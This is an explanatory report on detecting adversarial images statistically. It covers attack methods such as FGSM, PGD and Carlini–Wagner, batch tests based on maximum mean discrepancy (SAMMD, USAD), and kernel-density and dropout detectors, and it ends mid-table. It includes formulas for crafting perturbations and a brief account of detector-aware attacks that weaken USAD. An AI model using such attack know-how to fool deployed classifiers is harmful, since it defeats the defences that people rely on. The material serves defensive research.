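# Detecting adversarial images by their statistics, and why success is often confined to simple datasets

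## What is an adversarial image, and how does a statistical detector judge one?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "truck" or "seven", to a picture. Today it is almost always a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures. An adversarial image (or adversarial example) is one that someone has slightly changed so that the classifier gives the wrong label. A clean image has not been altered in this way. The standard illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is an altered photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced it by moving the pixel values up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the difference between the two pictures, even side by side.

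*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than noisy ones, even where the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. The effect depends on the direction of the change. The attacker can often also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to an arbitrary class, often with only a minimal perturbation.

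The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image x′ and the clean image x it came from, δ = x′ − x. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition: x′ is a valid adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and its distance from x is at most ε, for some small ε. That leaves open how to measure distance, and two measures dominate. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (A third, L0, counts the changed pixels.)

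L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, so this change is ten times as large as the first by L∞ but about a third as large by L2. L2 also grows with the size of the image, which makes it a poor basis for comparing datasets. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, so their "ε = 8" is 8/255, or about 0.03, on the 0-to-1 scale.

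Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. They hypothesize that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. If so, a perturbation is faint everywhere but far from random, and statistical detection depends on its pattern leaving a trace.

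### How attackers make them

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss measures how badly the classifier predicts the true label, and the gradient shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the loss and y is the true label. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, one of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

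The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, repeats this with many small steps and clips the image after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but starts from a random point within the allowed range. Carlini and colleagues consider the two so similar that testing a defence on both adds little.

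The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the output and makes large changes to only a few of them. This keeps the L0 distance small, whereas FGSM and BIM change nearly every pixel.

DeepFool searches for the shortest step that takes an image across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier switches from one label to another. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives that step. A network's boundary curves, so DeepFool approximates it as flat, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes.

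The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) treats the whole thing as an optimisation problem. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the L2 version as minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z gives the network's raw score for each class, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and the inner maximum runs over all other classes i. The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second pushes class t into the lead, and c sets the balance between them. The constant κ decides how big a lead is enough.

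With κ = 0, the CW search stops as soon as the image is barely across the boundary. DeepFool also stops there, as does JSMA, which changes pixels only until the label flips. BIM and PGD usually keep raising the loss for a set number of steps and tend to end deep inside the wrong class. CW with a large κ also tends to end there, producing what Carlini and Wagner call high-confidence adversarial examples. FGSM takes one step of fixed length and may land short of the boundary, just past it or far beyond.

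Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations are good for measuring how sensitive a classifier is, but that a real attacker who can change an image by a certain amount would use that freedom to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. This difference affects detection. A statistical test may flag an image on the border between "cat" and "dog" precisely because it is on the border, but a test that relies on this has no basis for flagging an image that the network confidently classifies as a typical dog.

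### The images

Four datasets recur in the experiments. The figures for the first three come from Carlini and Wagner and from *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021).

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Colour | Values per image | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | greyscale | 784 | 70,000 handwritten digits, 0 to 9 |
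| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | colour | 3,072 | 60,000 pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | colour | 12,288 | 110,000 pictures in 200 classes |
| ImageNet | varies; classifiers often read 224 × 224 | colour | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | photographs in 1,000 classes |

The tasks get harder down the table. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained classifiers that correctly labelled 98.73% of clean images on MNIST, 89.11% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has many more classes than CIFAR-10, but its images are still small, with about a twelfth as many values as an ordinary ImageNet input, so success on it doesn't show that a detector works on full-sized photographs.

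The size of the change an attacker is allowed to make also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits after a change of 0.25 to every pixel. The same change would be obvious on colour photographs. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their ImageNet experiments to an ε of 16 out of 255, about 0.06, because people see a perturbation of that size as slight noise, if they see it at all.

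### From features to a verdict

A statistical detector runs alongside the classifier. It computes features, which are numbers that describe the image, and turns them into a single score that is higher for images that look more adversarial. It flags the image if its score is above a threshold.

The simplest features are computed directly from the pixels. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a detector by Kherchouche and colleagues that borrows from research on image quality. For each pixel, it subtracts the average brightness of the neighbourhood and divides by the local contrast. In untouched photographs, the resulting values tend to follow a characteristic bell-shaped curve, which manipulation distorts. The detector fits such curves to the image and uses the numbers that describe them, such as their width and shape, as features. A second, much smaller classifier, trained on clean images and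 images attacked with PGD, uses these features to label the image clean or adversarial. None of these steps uses the classifier under attack.

Other detectors take their features from inside that classifier. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers, and the later layers reflect the content of the picture more than its pixels. A detector can check whether the numbers for a new image are close to those for clean training images with the same label. One such score is the density of training images around the new one. If the network labels an image "ship" but hardly any ships from the training set are nearby, something is probably wrong. The approach is appealing because an attack can't change the label without changing what happens inside the network.

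Other methods examine whole batches of images. They compare a set of clean images with a set of unknown origin to test whether both came from the same distribution. They can do this with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. A batch test can detect a shift too faint to see in any single image, but it cannot identify which images to discard, and it works only if an attacker sends many at once.

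Detectors also differ in their training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if it needs adversarial images from known attacks to learn its scoring rule. Such detectors may do worse on attacks that were not in their training data. Unsupervised detectors are trained only on clean images and flag images that deviate from them.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every image has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

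Papers differ on whether the output of a failed attack counts as an adversarial image. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the images that fooled the classifier, while Kurakin and colleagues count every output of an attack. The choice can matter a great deal. When Aldahdooh and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with an ε of 32/255, their classifier still labelled 77% of the images correctly, compared with 11% for the same attack on CIFAR-10. A detection rate over all those MNIST images would mostly reflect images that hadn't fooled the classifier.

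Experiments commonly test a detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) did with a pixel-statistics detector. On such a test, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. Any rule that flags both kinds of image equally often scores 50%, whether it flags everything, flags nothing or tosses a coin. An accuracy of 50% therefore means that the detector does not distinguish the two kinds, and 60% is only a little better.

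Adjusting the threshold to detect more adversarial images also tends to raise the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, clean images tend to get the higher scores, so reversing the scores would improve detection.

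An AUC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, though, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of about 75% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and only 50% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

In practice, a detector's performance matters most at low false alarm rates, because most images are clean. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are therefore correct, though the same detector would be 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. For half its alarms to be correct,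 the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Real base rates are hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues report one from a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which passes samples it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these samples, around 2%. At that base rate, with the 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from the example above, roughly 30% of alarms would be correct, even though the samples had already been selected as suspicious.

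### What the attacker knows

All these numbers depend on whether the attacker knew about the detector. An unaware attack targets only the classifier, so its images aren't designed to get past the detector. An aware attack tries to fool both, for instance by adding the detector's score to the quantity it minimises when searching for an image. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between aware attackers who have the detector's exact parameters and those who know only its type and how it was trained.

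"White-box" often means only that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, so the label doesn't show whether the attacker also knew about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, used white-box attacks throughout their comparison but assumed the attacker knew nothing about the detectors.

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, and they keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. By that standard, Carlini and colleagues consider stopping an unaware attack an "absolute bare-minimum" that in no way suggests a defence will survive further attacks. Yet *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) reports that the vast majority of the detector defences it reviews lack any evaluation against aware attacks.

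The phishing case suggests that some real attackers use much cruder methods than people in this debate assume. They cropped, masked and blurred their images and used no optimisation. The detectors discussed here may not catch such images, because their makers tuned and tested them on gradient attacks. When a test uses an attacker who is unaware of the detector, the result is probably best read as an upper limit on how well the detector will do against that attack. Failing means the detector is of no use against it, but even a detector that passes may do worse once the attacker adapts.

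This report tests the claim in *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* (2020) that most statistical detectors work only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where image statistics are fairly simple.

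## Can a statistical test tell a batch of adversarial images from a batch of clean ones?

The case for statistical detection starts from an argument that adversarial images cannot follow the same distribution as the images a classifier learned from. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues roughly as follows. A classifier learns what sevens look like from a finite training set, so it learns only an approximation of how real sevens are distributed. An adversarial seven still looks like a seven to a human, so it belongs to the real distribution. But if adversarial sevens followed the distribution the classifier learned, it would label them correctly and they would not be adversarial. They must therefore follow some other distribution. A consistent test detects any difference between two distributions once the samples are large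 enough, so it must eventually detect this one.

A good MNIST classifier mislabels about 1% of clean digits and, by definition, every successful adversarial one, so anyone with the true labels could separate the two sets almost perfectly. But a defender who had those labels would not need the classifier, so a practical test has to measure some other property. The argument doesn't establish how much that property differs between the two sets, and detecting the difference may take a million images. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a small, fixed number of images is enough as a hypothesis to check.

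### Maximum mean discrepancy

Take any function that turns an image into a number, such as its average brightness, and compare its mean over clean images with its mean over suspect ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap that any function f in a chosen family produces:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of | E f(x) − E f(y) |

Here x is a random image from the clean distribution P, y is one from the suspect distribution Q, and E stands for the average. The family needs a limit, because a function that is free to jump at individual images can separate any two samples. A kernel k(x, y), which gives the similarity of two images as a number, sets that limit: the family contains only functions that are weighted sums of k and stay below a fixed size. The maximum then has a simple formula:

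MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity of two clean images, plus the average similarity of two suspect images, minus twice the average similarity of a clean and a suspect image. If the two distributions are the same, these terms cancel. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²), for which MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. The bandwidth b sets how far apart two images can be and still count as similar. To estimate MMD² from samples, one averages k over the available pairs for each term, leaving out pairs of an image with itself.

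Suppose the clean "images" are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the suspect ones are 5, 6 and 7, and b = 2. The kernel gives 0.779 for numbers that are 1 apart, 0.368 for 2 apart, 0.105 for 3 apart and less than 0.02 for 4 or more apart. Each set has two pairs at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so its average similarity is 0.642. The nine pairs across the sets average 0.071. The estimate of MMD² is 0.642 + 0.642 − 2 × 0.071 = 1.14.

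### The permutation test

Whether 1.14 is a lot depends on what chance alone would produce. The permutation test answers this by shuffling. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, give the procedure in full:

1. Compute MMD² for the clean set and the suspect set.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them out into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the new sets.
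4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times, R.
5. Count the shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by R + 1. The result is the p-value. If it is at or below a chosen level, usually 0.05, flag the batch.

If the suspect batch is clean, the label "suspect" is arbitrary, so the original value is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values. It therefore lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. A badly chosen kernel makes the test miss adversarial batches, but the 5% limit on flagging clean ones holds for any kernel.

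The six numbers above can be divided into two sets of three in 20 ways. The original division and its mirror image give 1.14, and the other 18 give values between −0.47 and 0.13. (The estimate can fall below zero because it leaves out the self-pairs.) The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest possible with three numbers on each side, so the test cannot flag the batch at the 5% level, however different the two sets are. With four numbers on each side, there are 70 divisions, and an equally clear separation would give 2/70 = 0.03.

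### The first experiments

Grosse and colleagues first measured MMD between the MNIST training digits and various altered digits, using a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and sets of 1,000 images.

| Set compared with the training digits | MMD |
|---|---|
| Clean test digits | 0.105 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel changed | 0.100 |
| JSMA, about 20 pixels changed | 0.140 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 |
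| Clean digits, mirrored | 0.306 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Clean digits, blurred | 1.021 |

The first row is the baseline, the distance between two clean sets. FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel, produces distances two to six times as large. The distance for JSMA is barely above the baseline, and the distance for the one-pixel attack on a decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels) is no higher than the baseline. Mirrored digits score higher than digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.07, and blurred digits score higher than either FGSM set. MMD can therefore detect that a set of images is different, but not whether anyone was trying to fool a classifier.

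They then ran a resampling test at the 5% level, 200 times for each batch size, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test flagged all 200 batches. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as expected at that level. Confident detection required batches of 50 images for FGSM at ε = 0.275, 100 for JSMA, and only 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. The test did not confidently detect the decision-tree attack even with batches of 500. The FGSM result is less impressive than it sounds because a change of 0.275 to every pixel of a digit is easy to see. MNIST was also the only image dataset, as the other two contained Android app features and blood serum measurements.

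Testing one class at a time somewhat reduced the number of images needed. Images of a single digit, such as seven, vary less than images of all the digits together, so a shift among them is easier to detect. For JSMA on MNIST, the necessary batch fell from 100 images to 50. Adversarial images can be grouped by their true label or by the wrong label the classifier gave them. Grosse and colleagues write that the wrong label works better, but their table shows better results for the true one. The discrepancy matters because a defender knows only the label the classifier gave.

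These tests cannot determine whether a single image is adversarial, because one image provides almost no information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test on single images, along with some simple outlier rules, but many of these methods could not handle so many pixels. To judge individual images, they instead retrained the classifier with an extra output class for adversarial ones.

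### The test fails against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner repeated the batch test on images from their own CW attack, which was not designed to evade the test. The test correctly classified clean batches as clean, but it also classified as clean batches of 100 adversarial MNIST digits and a batch of 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, one for every image in the test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial images.

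The MNIST result is weaker evidence against the test than the CIFAR-10 result. Detecting JSMA had already required batches of 100 images, so a subtler attack might need a few hundred. Small batches can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because there were no more test images to add.

The sizes of the perturbations explain much of this. FGSM at ε = 0.275 moves an MNIST digit by an L2 distance of up to 0.275 × √784 = 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 2.05 on MNIST and only 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.169 is about 0.003 per value, less than one step of an 8-bit image file. Two different pictures whose values typically differ by 0.2 are about 11 apart. Perturbing one of them by 0.169, in a direction unrelated to their difference, changes that distance by about 0.001. A Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on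 such distances, so its values hardly change.

### A kernel on the classifier's features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and got the same failure. Their result also settles a small worry about Carlini and Wagner's written description of the test, which has one inequality backwards. But they blame the failure on how MMD had been used, and argue that the earlier tests left out three things.

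The first is a suitable measure of similarity. A Gaussian kernel on pixels gives equal weight to every pixel, although an attack works by changing what the classifier makes of the picture. Gao and colleagues therefore take their features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, where they found that clean and adversarial images differ more than in the earlier layers they compared. Their kernel is

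k(x, y) = [(1 − λ) · s(x, y) + λ] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The q part ensures that MMD is still zero only if the two distributions are identical. They call the result semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD.

The second omission is that the earlier tests did not tune the bandwidth b. MMD shrinks towards zero if b is too large, because all images then count as similar, or too small, because none do. SAMMD uses part of the data to choose λ and the two bandwidths that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far the signal stands out from the noise. It then runs the test on the rest. The tuning needs no labels for individual images.

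The third is independence. The permutation test assumes that the images in a batch are independent draws, but an attacker may make four adversarial images from one photograph, or attack images from the classifier's training set. Such dependence can push the false alarm rate above 5%. SAMMD replaces the shuffling with the "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random weights and lets neighbouring weights be correlated, to mimic dependence among the images. Ignoring dependence can't explain why the earlier tests missed attacks, because it causes too many alarms. The correction was also slight in practice, because neighbouring weights have a correlation of under 1% with the setting that worked best on clean images.

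Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD mostly on sets of 500 images and report test power, the share of adversarial batches that the test flags.

- On CIFAR-10, with ε between 6/255 and 20/255, SAMMD had the highest power of all the tests they compared, against all six attacks.
- On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, SAMMD again did best, and the stronger tests in the comparison generally found attacks easier to detect than on CIFAR-10. It flagged 5.3% of clean batches.
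- On Tiny ImageNet they tried only two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack (a standard bundle of four attacks). SAMMD was best again, with false alarms at 4.9%.

Not every feature from inside a classifier works with MMD. When the test was run on two kinds of feature borrowed from single-image detectors, its false alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 batches went far above 5%, and both kinds were dropped from the comparison.

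Two details of the set-up made detection easier. Each evaluation used 500 suspect images for tuning and up to 500 more for testing, so a single verdict could use 1,000 images. The perturbations were also much larger than those in the failed re-test. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.7, ten times Carlini and Wagner's average of 0.169. The old pixel-based test failed on these larger perturbations too, so the new kernel is an improvement, but it's less clear that SAMMD would have detected the original attack.

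### Measuring spread as well as position

Collecting a batch of 500 images can take a long time, but SAMMD misses more attacks when batches are small. When Zhou and colleagues ran it against PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, it flagged 83% of batches of 50, 49% of batches of 20 and 29% of batches of 10. They attribute this weakness to MMD, which compares the average position of the two sets in the space that the kernel defines. With few images, MMD mainly detects a shift of the suspect images as a group, so it can miss adversarial images that are more scattered or more tightly bunched than clean ones around much the same centre.

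The toy example shows the difference. Compare the clean numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the suspect numbers 0, 2 and 4, which have the same centre but twice the spread. The estimate of MMD² is −0.23, so the test finds nothing. USAD, which is short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, replaces MMD with two other statistics. The first, variance discrepancy, measures the spread of a set as

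V = 1 − (average similarity of two different members)

and takes the squared difference of the two spreads. (This is the form for a Gaussian kernel, which gives every image a similarity of 1 with itself.) The clean numbers have V = 0.36 and the suspect numbers V = 0.75, a squared difference of 0.15. For the earlier suspects 5, 6 and 7, which have moved without spreading out, variance discrepancy is exactly zero. Each statistic can miss what the other finds. In USAD the kernel compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

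The second statistic measures how much those features vary under noise. USAD adds faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/255, to each image 200 times and computes a covariance matrix, which shows how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. It then compares the matrices from the clean set with those from the suspect set, using the MMD formula with a kernel for matrices. The idea is that adversarial images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a little noise has a larger effect. The permutation test uses a weighted combination of the two statistics that accounts for their correlation on clean data.

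USAD flagged every batch from the same PGD attack on CIFAR-10, even batches of 10 images. The next table gives the test power of both methods for batches of 50 PGD images. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Dataset and classifier | Test | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
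|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SAMMD | 19.2% | 20.0% | 83.2% | 98.6% |
| | USAD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SAMMD | 9.0% | 16.9% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| | USAD | 21.7% | 81.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | SAMMD | 54.5% | 60.6% | 94.9% | 100% |
| | USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tests also worked on ImageNet, and their results depended at least as much on the classifier and on ε as on the dataset. Both tests did better on ImageNet with the vision transformer than on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, the ImageNet results were the worst in the table, at least at small ε. At ε = 8/255, every figure in the table is above 97%. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5% on both datasets. In one run on clean CIFAR-10 batches, it was 3.8% for USAD and 4.0% for SAMMD.

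USAD also comes closer to detecting attacks as small as those in the failed re-test. Zhou and colleagues ran attacks on CIFAR-10 that limited the L2 distance instead of ε, and USAD detected batches of 50 almost perfectly from a distance of 64/255, or 0.25. That is still a little above Carlini and Wagner's 0.169, and the two results come from different networks.

The exact figures call for caution. The iterative attacks took only five steps, whereas Gao and colleagues used 20. All the ImageNet batches for a given attack came from a single pool of 500 adversarial images. The baseline results are also inconsistent. SAMMD has a power of 83% in one table and 56% in another for what looks like the same experiment (PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, batches of 50). USAD's lead is large enough to remain despite this, but its size is uncertain.

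The two groups also disagree about how well SAMMD works when the attacker targets a different network from the one that supplies the test's features. Gao and colleagues found that it still worked when the attacker used ResNet-34 and the defender ResNet-18, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues found that its power against AutoAttack fell from 99.5% to below 40% when the attacker used one of three other networks, while USAD's stayed at 100%.

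An attacker who knows about USAD can weaken it, at least when batches are very small. Zhou and colleagues gave PGD the additional objective of keeping the detection statistic small. With 10 images per batch, the test's power fell from 100% to 19% using variance discrepancy alone, and to 82% using full USAD. With 20 images per batch, full USAD had a power of 99.8%.

### Where a batch verdict is useful

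A batch test suits a defender who receives many images from one source and can act against that source. Gao and colleagues imagine a company that pays outside annotators for labelled pictures and wants to know which annotators have slipped in adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues consider a running service that tests each window of recent queries. After an alarm, it could slow down the sender, call in a person, or switch on a detector that needs more computation. One USAD test on 50 ImageNet pictures took about 0.8 seconds. A video can also serve as a batch. In a small trial, USAD flagged 81.5% of 65 attacked clips, though these covered only two kinds of activity.

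The 5% false alarm rate applies to each batch, so a service that tests 1,000 clean batches a day would get about 50 false alarms. It could set a much stricter level than 5%, but would then need more shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 shuffles is 1/101.

A harder problem is dilution, when a batch mixes adversarial images with clean ones. With ε = 4/255 and batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images, USAD flagged 90% of batches in which 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. Variance discrepancy alone did better at the lower share, flagging 78%. Larger batches help, but Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share takes about four times as many images for the same power, and the clean reference set has to grow as well. In their experiment with 100 reference images and ε = 8/255, when one image in ten was adversarial, power was 65% for batches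 of 50 and 96% for batches of 1,000. At shares of 1% or 2%, no test they tried had much power. The phishing pages described earlier, about 2% of which were adversarial, fall in that range, and an attacker who needs only one image to get through can keep the share far below that.

An alarm also doesn't prove that there was an attack. The test checks whether two sets follow the same distribution, and a new camera, a change of season or a batch of mirrored digits could make them differ. Zhou and colleagues accept that harmless shifts may set off USAD, which depends on clean reference images that match current conditions. In the one harmless shift they examined, the two statistics still separated the shifted batches from the adversarial ones. But that comparison requires knowing what an adversarial batch looks like, while the permutation test doesn't require that knowledge.

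USAD can help somewhat in deciding which images in a flagged batch to discard. Both of its statistics can be split into a contribution from each image, so inspection can start with the images that contribute most. The 5% guarantee does not cover this ranking.

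## Which features of the classifier describe the region where adversarial images lie?

A batch test only has to find that two sets of images differ, but a detector that judges a single image needs a description of where adversarial images lie. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls this place the adversarial region, a connected region around an adversarial image in which every point fools the classifier in a similar way. The points can be images, with one coordinate per pixel value, or features, with one coordinate per number that a layer of the classifier outputs.

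Most attempts to describe the region assume that clean images lie on a manifold, a thin curved sheet inside a space with far more dimensions. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, but real sevens differ from one another in only a few ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness. Nearly every direction leads off the sheet, towards pictures nobody would draw, such as a seven covered in faint grey speckle. An attacker who slightly changes every pixel will almost certainly move the image off the sheet, but only by a small distance.

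*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three places where the altered image can end up. Suppose an attacker changes a seven until the network labels it a three. The image may have crossed the decision boundary but still be far from all real threes. It may be close to both the real threes and the boundary. Or it may be close to the real threes but far from the boundary, for instance in a pocket of the sheet. A measure of distance from the real threes should detect the first kind of image, and a measure of the classifier's uncertainty should detect the second, but neither works well on an image in a pocket.

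Adversarial images can also overlap with clean ones in the features that matter most to the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2017) studied one of the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. They used 50,000 clean photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones. Along the two leading directions, the adversarial images fell in the middle of the clean ones. Along some of the last directions, where clean images hardly vary, a number of adversarial images were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean. A detector that used those last directions reached 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because the network barely uses them, so an attacker could make an image look normal along those directions and still have it misclassified.

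It isn't clear which layer to examine either. Gao and colleagues saw the largest differences for their batch test in the second-to-last layer, and Ma and colleagues found that their measure separates adversarial images from normal ones better in deeper layers. But *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that earlier layers often worked better than the last one, for instance on DeepFool images. The three studies used different measures, so the best layer may depend on the measure.

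### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues combined two measures. Kernel density is the average similarity between the new image and the training images that carry the label the classifier has just given it:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here t is the label, Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, which the sum runs over, φ(x) is the list of numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for x, and σ is the bandwidth. For example, if φ(x) is a single number, the training images have values 1, 2 and 3, and σ = 2, then a new image with value 2 has a density of 0.85 and one with value 5 has a density of 0.16. A detector flags images with a low density.

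Detection by low density assumes that an attack can change the label without moving the image's features in among those of training images with the new label. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM. The density for the true label fell while the density for the wrong label rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the classifier changed its answer. If an attack continues past that point, the image may therefore end up with a fairly high density for the wrong label.

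The other measure uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Normally all units are on once training is over. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout running, put the same image through the network T = 50 times, and measure how much the answers vary:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖(1/T) · Σ ŷₜ‖²

Here ŷₜ is the list of class probabilities from run t. If a two-class network answers (0.9, 0.1) every time, U is 0. If it answers (0.9, 0.1) in half the runs and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Using U for detection assumes that dropping units can change the label of an adversarial image but not of a clean one. The theoretical support is a proof that a network trained with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a type of model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. U only works on networks that use dropout.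 The survey *Adversarial Examples* considers this a drastic limitation, because newer networks can get better results with another technique, batch normalisation.

Feinman and colleagues tested both measures on images that their networks had labelled correctly before the attack. They ran two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table shows how often each attack raised an image's uncertainty or lowered its density, and the AUC of a simple classifier that uses both measures. They trained this classifier on labelled adversarial images from all of these attacks. The "clean" side of the test included images with random noise of the same size as the perturbations, so the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting noise alone.

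| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, MNIST | Density fell, CIFAR-10 | AUC, MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% | 70.1% | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 83.4% | 98.0% | 76.4% | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
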